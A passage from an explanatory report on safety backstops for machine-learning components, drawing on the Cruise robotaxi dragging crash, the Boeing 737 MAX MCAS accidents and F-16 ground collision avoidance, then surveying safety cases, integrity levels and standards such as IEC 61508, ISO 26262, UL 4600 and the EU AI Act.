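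*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi had tracked the woman since well before she stepped into the road. Almost five seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the other car already showed that the two might collide, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users, and it kept accelerating. After the other car struck her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently.

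The robotaxi had a backstop that did not need to identify her. It treated the occupied space ahead as a possible person, but it sent the brake command only a quarter of a second before contact. The robotaxi had slowed by just 0.5 mph, to 18.6 mph, when they collided. Exponent calculated that it would have avoided her if it had braked about half a second earlier, when she entered its lane.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose whether to stay still or pull over out of traffic, based on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this frontal collision as a side impact, partly because the woman was so close to the car that its body blocked the lidar's view of her, and so it chose to pull over. The car had also misjudged its position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck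 and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it didn't need to pull over.

The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it had stopped, too soon for any human to intervene. Remote staff in Arizona were supposed to assist after a collision, but by the time they connected, within about five seconds of the impact, the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote staff, because its recent data showed that it had probably hit someone.

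A simpler monitor ended the dragging. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, so a front wheel began to spin. The software detected the wheel slip, entered a degraded mode and slowed the car to a stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Her legs were in a camera's view the whole time, but the software never classified or tracked them.

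A prescribed fallback to a minimal risk condition is only as reliable as the component that selects it. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped door but is terrible when a person is under the car. A fixed rule to stay put after any impact that might involve a person would have removed the need to choose. It would also have blocked a lane, and Cruise and the city were already at odds over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

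Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 10 to 100 times per billion miles. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. The comparison is loose, since a risk of serious injury is not a death, but it shows that one rare fault in a fallback can matter to the safety of the whole vehicle. Cruise would have needed 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the fault causes fewer than one per 100 million miles. It recalled the software on all 950 of its systems and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

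Waiting for a human would probably have helped here, but it is not always enough because the human can be wrong, as the remote agent was about the school bus in Austin.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Published investigations of backstops for learned components are hard to find outside driving. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved no machine learning, but they tested the assumptions, common to many backstops, that a fixed function receives correct data and that a person will step in promptly if the data are wrong.

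On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false high reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

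As the backstop, the pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control column, then cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that they would need about four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react, but their actual responses were very different.

| Occasion | Response to unwanted MCAS movement |
|---|---|
| Assumed in the safety analysis | About 4 seconds |
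| Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | More than 10 seconds, with an outcome the pilot judged catastrophic |
| Lion Air, the day before the crash | Crew cut the power after several movements and landed safely |
| Lion Air, crash flight | Captain countered more than 20 movements, but the crew never cut the power |
| Ethiopian Airlines, crash flight | Crew cut the power about 35 seconds after the first movement |

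The simulator result comes from a US congressional inquiry, and the others come from the accident investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The Lion Air captain reacted in time to counter one movement after another, but he did not identify the cause, which takes longer than a reflex. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

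US investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement alone, without the shaking control column and the several airspeed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor also sets off. The pilots in the accidents had to diagnose the fault amid these alarms, which pointed to other problems. The same criticism would apply to the factory's owner if the remote operator's drills always presented one clear alert on an otherwise quiet screen.

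Bloomfield and Rushby list the MCAS crashes among "system failures", which often arise from unexpected interactions between components that each meet their requirements. The MCAS software did what its designers had specified, so proving that it met the specification would not have prevented the crashes. Boeing's redesign compares both angle-of-attack sensors and allows MCAS to act only once each time the angle gets too high.

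### Ground collision avoidance in fighters

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, also takes control from the pilot, but its record is much better. It is designed to prevent pilots from flying an intact aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ slightly. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, the highest count of pilots. Neither page is dated, so a single later incident may explain the difference. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s.

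Some of these pilots could not have saved themselves. Popular Science describes two who lost consciousness during hard manoeuvres over Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery. The automation acted first and the pilots joined in when they could, the reverse of the order Uber and Boeing relied on.

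Several features help explain the difference. The ground does not move and is already mapped, so the system does not have to classify anything. Its single recovery manoeuvre is right in nearly every case, whereas Cruise's software had to choose between two responses. Its first design rule is "do no harm", so it stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, while MCAS had no such check on its sensor.

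Auto GCAS and Uber's braking software were both designed to act late to avoid false alarms. Auto GCAS then carries out a full recovery, but Uber's software did not brake hard if the collision had become unavoidable.

The rate of unnecessary Auto GCAS activations is much harder to establish. Air Combat Command repeats the requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision, but gives no rate. Neither does a Service to America Medals profile of the system's engineers. According to the profile, pilots resisted the system at first because they feared nuisance alerts and did not want to give up control, but the first save, within weeks of installation, changed many minds. This is evidence that pilots accepted the system, which they probably would not have done if false recoveries were common.

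The count of saves is also only weak evidence of the system's reliability. If the system had faced exactly 12 real demands and succeeded on all of them, its pfd, $p$, would be no worse than about one in five with 95% confidence, since $(1-p)^{12} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 0.22$. This bound would be higher if there were also crashes that the system should have prevented. The Air Force Research Laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents must therefore rest on analysis and testing as well as on the saves.

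### What case records leave out

Crashes are investigated, but there is often no public record of successful interventions. In June 2020, an F-22 pilot over Alaska became disoriented and lost control, and the collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center disclosed the details only later, according to EurAsian Times. The public is even less likely to learn of a near miss on a test drive in which the operator brakes in time.

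Accident reports are a poor guide to how well backstops work, because an error that a backstop corrects doesn't cause an accident. Suppose one company's backstop has corrected 99 of its classifier's 100 dangerous errors, and another company's backstop has failed on the only error it faced. Each company has had one accident, and in each case investigators find that both the classifier and the backstop failed. The two reports could look much the same, although the first backstop is excellent and the second may be worthless.

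Companies also influence which details of an accident become public. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging in their first meetings with regulators. They meant to let a video show it, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the whole video clearly. California's motor vehicle department later suspended Cruise's permit, in part because the department had learned of the dragging from another agency.

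Even the published investigations have gaps. Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the officials they had briefed, and its review did not cover the cars' safety. Exponent examined the technical causes, but Stanford CIS notes that the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. The sources also differ on how the robotaxi hit the woman. According to Cruise's recall report, the first car threw her onto the ground in front of the robotaxi, but Koopman concludes from the two investigations that she was at least partly on the robotaxi's bonnet before it ran over her.

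Government investigators can demand more information, but they also usually start from reported harm. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Those four reports could show that a problem existed, but to estimate how common it was, NHTSA would also have needed to know how many pedestrians the cars had met and how often a human operator or backup system had to correct the driving software. Companies can log these corrections, but they seldom publish the totals.

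## What do standards and regulators accept as evidence?

An assessor who has to approve the factory vehicle can ask for the logs, brake tests and wiring diagrams, even if the manufacturer hasn't published them, and can refuse approval without them. Somebody still has to explain why these documents, taken together, show that the vehicle is safe enough, and this explanation is called the assurance case.

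### Building the case for the factory vehicle

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something, such as a test result, that establishes a fact, and an argument links the two. A test showing that the vehicle stops within 1.6 metres supports the claim that it stops short of people only if the argument adds that the scanner trips at 3.7 metres and that people in the aisle walk no faster than 1.6 m/s.

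*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Britain's defence research laboratory, includes a template for a learned sensor behind a safety monitor. The template splits the top claim into three: that the sensor performs as stated, that the guards detect when the system may leave its permitted envelope, and that the recovery action brings it back. It has no numbered claim for the separation between sensor and guard, which it covers mainly in a "side claim" explaining why the other claims together support the top one. Separation has its own row in the table because it matters so much for the factory vehicle.

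| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera channel misses at most 3 people in 1,000 | Record of representative encounters with this version of the classifier; records of how the training data were collected and labelled | The supplier retrains the classifier, or the test included too few crouching people |
| The scanner detects every departure from the permitted envelope in time | Calculation of the trip distance; test objects placed across the whole scanning field; longest measured delay | A load sticks out above the scanner's beam |
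| The vehicle stops within 1.6 metres of the trip | Repeated stops with the heaviest load on the worst permitted floor; brake inspections | Somebody mops the aisle, or the linings wear |
| Nothing the classifier does can disable or delay the scanner | Wiring diagrams; tests in which engineers crash and overload the classifier's computer | The two share a power supply, or a software setting lets the vehicle ignore the scanner |
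| Together, these keep the vehicle's pfd below its target | The two-channel bound, with an allowance for shared doubt | Both channels use the same brakes |

The template distinguishes three types of guard. A behaviour guard checks the system's actions against limits, as the scanner circuit does. An environment guard checks for conditions that the classifier cannot handle. For example, the factory might fit a light meter that slows the vehicle when the lamps fail. A health guard examines the classifier itself. It can, for instance, alter the parts of an image that most influenced the label and count how often the label stays the same. An unfamiliar image may keep the same wrong label after every alteration, so a health guard cannot replace an environment guard.

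Engineers can test the light meter by switching off the lamps. The health guard is harder to test, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect that testing it will take more varied data than validating the classifier did. The factory can avoid most of that work by not relying on the health guard in its safety claim.

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, as when the log shows that the vehicle touched somebody. An undercutting defeater leaves the claim unsupported, as when engineers ran every stopping test on new brakes. The owner can respond with more evidence, a simpler design or a narrower claim, such as one that covers only dry floors.

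Bloomfield and colleagues worked with experts at workshops to list typical defeaters for monitors. These include guards that respond too slowly, are so sensitive that they make the wider system less safe, or perform poorly in the same situations as the sensor. They also mention the human who takes over when a guard fails, but mark this as outside the template's scope. An owner who relies on the remote operator therefore has to build that part of the case without the template.

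### Dividing integrity levels

Engineers also have to decide how rigorously to develop each part. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Civil aviation has five development assurance levels, from E up to A. A safety function typically gets a numerical limit on random hardware failures and a set of required development methods for avoiding design mistakes. For software, an integrity level such as SIL 3 is therefore mostly evidence of a demanding, documented development process, not a measured failure rate.

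Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examine how to divide the levels when one part uses machine learning. A learned component used alone would have to meet the whole requirement. They think such a design is unlikely to be acceptable unless the safety requirements are minimal, because there is no broadly accepted way to determine the component's failure rate.

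One traditional pattern puts a simple monitor at level A beside a complex function at level C. The monitor can reject a wrong output, but the aircraft then loses the function. Another pattern adds a backup. In conventional software, the primary is at level A and the backup at level C. Fenn and colleagues consider the reverse, with an AI primary at level C and a simple backup at level A. However, the primary must detect its own failure and hand over to the backup, which a classifier that is confidently wrong will not do. Designers can solve this by combining the patterns, with both the monitor and the backup at level A, which is essentially a Simplex architecture.

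Under current aviation practice, the AI part can drop from A to C only on three conditions:

1. The AI part must still reach level C, and designers can take credit for the monitor only once. If the factory's owner had relaxed the requirements on the whole camera channel because of the scanner, the supplier could not relax them again for the classifier inside it.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the AI part in all operating conditions.
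3. No failure of the AI part may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think isolation could satisfy the third condition, but doubt that anyone can satisfy the first two for a learned component. There is no agreed way to show that a neural network has reached a given level, and many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned.

The second condition is easier to meet in the factory aisle because the scanner measures the hazard instead of detecting wrong labels. Whatever mistake the classifier makes, the vehicle can hit a person only after that person comes within 3.7 metres. This does not work at the plastic curtain because the scanner cannot distinguish hazards from other objects.

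Two design choices that seem harmless can also undermine the division. If the same software cleans up the camera image for both the classifier and its monitor, that software needs the monitor's higher level. Some car designs also accept a smaller safety margin when the risk seems low, as if the factory shortened the scanner's trip distance at night. Fenn and colleagues object that this conflicts with the aircraft design principle that margins exist to cover unforeseen conditions.

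### Doers, checkers and independence

Outside aviation, engineers often call the complex part the doer and the part that watches it the checker. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) presents a tool that chooses such patterns for embedded software and selects the processor cores that run each part. The paper shows how the protection depends on where the checker runs, although it is not about machine learning.

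| Where the checker runs | Faults of the doer that it covers |
|---|---|
| On the same core | Systematic faults, because the checker uses a different algorithm |
| On another core | Random hardware faults |
| On another core of a different type | Random hardware faults, and systematic faults tied to one type of core or its development tools |

These simple pairs are for functions up to SIL 2. For SIL 3, the tool's catalogue has a pattern that puts the doer and checker on separate circuit cards, because cores on one card share power and a clock. A stronger pattern, for SIL 3 and 4, uses two checkers that also check each other. Its doer may be two levels below the function's requirement, similar to the gap between aviation's levels A and C. None of these patterns covers a design fault that recurs in every version of the software, such as a shared assumption that nobody runs in the aisle.

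If software for functions with different SILs runs together, IEC 61508 requires engineers to develop all of it to the highest level unless they can show independence. For ordinary software, that mainly costs money. In the estimates that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki use by default, SIL 1 software costs 1.13 times as much as software with no safety requirement, and SIL 3 software costs 5.18 times as much. No accepted process can develop a neural network to SIL 3, so spending more on a classifier would not help. If the factory ran its classifier on the same core as SIL 3 scanner logic, with nothing to separate them, the safety case would fail.

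Independence means that no single fault, and no output of the classifier, can stop the checker from doing its job. SafeDSE counts certified partitioning, such as a hypervisor can provide, as evidence of independence. But the tool assumes that cores interfere only through the communication bus, and not through shared memory or caches, which engineers have to confirm on the actual chip. Separate hardware is not always enough either, as the clash between Uber's and Volvo's radars showed.

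SafeDSE also generates a safety argument for the design it has chosen, and a separate program re-checks the design. These checks supported between 49% and 62% of the lowest-level claims in the generated arguments. No arrangement of cores can settle the remaining claims. In the factory, a program could confirm that the scanner and classifier share no processor, but it could not confirm that 3.7 metres is far enough.

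An update to a classifier can compromise its independence as well as its accuracy. Lee and colleagues warn that companies using other firms' language models may not control when those models change, and so cannot keep the version they assessed. The factory's owner could face the same problem if a supplier updates its classifier remotely, and should block updates until somebody has reviewed the case.

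### Rules for industrial machines

IEC 61508 has well-established requirements for a scanner circuit but none written for a trained classifier. Its second edition, from 2010, mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and recommends against that at SIL 2 and above. The main guidance on this gap is a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. The British standards catalogue lists it as current, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

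TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes how much the AI affects safety. At level A1 the AI can make decisions within the safety function, at C it affects that function only indirectly, and at D it has no effect because the two are strictly separated. Levels A2, B1 and B2 cover diagnostics and development tools. The technology class describes how far engineers can show that the AI is safe. Existing standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known at publication. Deep learning models probably belong to Class II or III.

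The factory's classifier belongs at level C only if the scanner alone makes the vehicle safe enough. The classifier affects how often the scanner has to act, and the report gives a changed demand rate as an example of that level. But the bound without the camera is 0.01, which is far too high. If the owner lowers it by multiplying by the camera channel's 0.003, the vehicle's safety depends on the classifier, which puts the classifier at level A1. The owner then needs Class II evidence for the 0.003. The owner could instead lower the bound with a better scanner.

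The report describes three architectures, any of which may be enough:

- a non-AI backup, with a monitor that switches to it
- a supervisor that keeps the AI within safe limits
- several models whose outputs go to a voter

The first two match the deterministic backups described earlier. Voting needs the most care. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five sensors are each right 90% of the time, the majority vote is right 99.1% of the time, but they add that this requires the sensors' errors to be independent, or a known limit on how dependent they are.

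TR 5469 also separates two kinds of test. Engineers validate a stopping function on site by repeating the stop enough times to show that it stays within its limits. To verify that a system detects people, they need a large test database, and the target failure rate determines its size.

The report is guidance, so nobody can certify a vehicle as meeting it. Its successor, TS 22440, is to contain requirements. Part 1 covers the use of non-AI safety functions to keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

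### Rules for cars

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and grades requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D. It lets designers split a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. In the most uneven split, one part must meet the full ASIL D requirement and the other needs only ordinary quality management. A developer can therefore put an unrated classifier in front of an ASIL D guard, but the safety claim then depends entirely on the guard.

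ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but a classifier can miss a pedestrian when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of a design. The developer has to search for situations that could cause such hazards, set a criterion for acceptable risk, and show that the remaining risk meets it. Remedies include restricting where the system operates and handing control to the driver. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) builds on both standards for AI components. It requires an assurance argument that covers the training data as well as the design, and treats monitoring and redundancy as possible safety measures.

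UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), is an American standard for autonomous products that work without a human supervisor. It requires a safety case, independent assessment, and indicators that show during operation whether the case still holds. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as part of a trend towards standards that set goals and leave the developer to show how the product meets them. This approach suits unusual designs, but the result depends heavily on how hard the assessor looks for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case.

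United Nations rules bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation 157, on lane keeping, recognises the driver as the first backstop and an automatic stop as the second. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a broader draft regulation for automated driving and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, manufacturers must present a safety case and have their safety management audited, and authorities test the vehicle.

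### Rules for aircraft

ASTM F3269, the run-time assurance standard, comes closest to the factory's arrangement. Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, but doubt that it extends easily to learned perception.

The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers AI that assists a human or works in a team with one, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates AI trained and frozen before use from AI that keeps learning, and proposes starting with low-risk uses. Neither the concept paper nor the roadmap gives developers a general route to approval for a neural network at level A.

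### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

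Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The factory vehicle falls in the second group, if the high-risk duties apply to it at all. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the laws for those sectors.

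The two articles require human oversight but treat a backup as one option among several, which seems backwards for a fast machine. In the factory aisle, only the scanner is fast enough to protect people. Other product-safety rules may still require it.

### Does required oversight work?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot provide the oversight such policies require. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because officials feel able to adopt a flawed algorithm when a person is nominally in charge of it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest to the machine may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Both papers predate the EU AI Act, but the criticism fits Article 14, which sets no limit on the overseer's miss rate or response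 time. A company could train an operator and install a screen and a stop button without ever measuring whether the operator notices anything, which would provide only procedural assurance.

Defenders of the Act can point to the word "effectively". An operator who cannot respond in time does not oversee the vehicle effectively, so an assessor could reject the arrangement. The Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the companies that use them must choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. A single numerical standard would hardly suit both a recruitment tool and a chemical plant. One of the main reasons for having a human operator is to handle situations that nobody foresaw, and nobody can measure in advance how well a person will do that.

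These replies justify leaving a number out of the law, but the overseer still needs to be tested. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the planned oversight works. The factory could do this cheaply with the known-answer images and unannounced drills described earlier. If a hazard leaves the operator only seconds to respond, a drill would just confirm that the operator should get no credit for reducing the risk, and the assessor should ask for an automatic backup instead.

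The table compares the rules by the backstop each one recognises and the kind of assurance it requires.

| Rule | Backstop it recognises | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A separate safety function, such as a hard-wired trip | Failure bound for random hardware faults; procedural assurance for software |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469; TS 22440 in preparation | Non-AI backup, supervisor with limits, or several models with a voter | Guidance only: procedural assurance, with statistical limits on errors |
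| ISO 26262 | An independent guard that takes the higher ASIL | Failure bound for random hardware faults; procedural assurance for software |
| ISO 21448 | Restricted use, or handover to the driver | Evidence that remaining risk meets a set criterion, which can be a failure bound |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Monitoring and redundancy around the AI component | Procedural assurance, through an argument about data and design |
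| UL 4600 | Any backstop that the safety case justifies without a human supervisor | Procedural assurance, with indicators measured in operation |
| ASTM F3269 | A trusted monitor with recovery functions | Conditional guarantee where engineers prove the recovery; otherwise procedural assurance |
| EASA and FAA guidance on machine learning | Mainly a human who works with the AI | Procedural assurance, still in development |
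| UN Regulation 157 and the 2026 draft | A driver, then an automatic stop; in the draft, whatever the safety case supports | Set tests and audits, without a bound on the failure rate |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person who can intervene or stop the system | Procedural assurance |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Backup or fail-safe plans, as an option | Declared accuracy, without a failure bound for the whole system |
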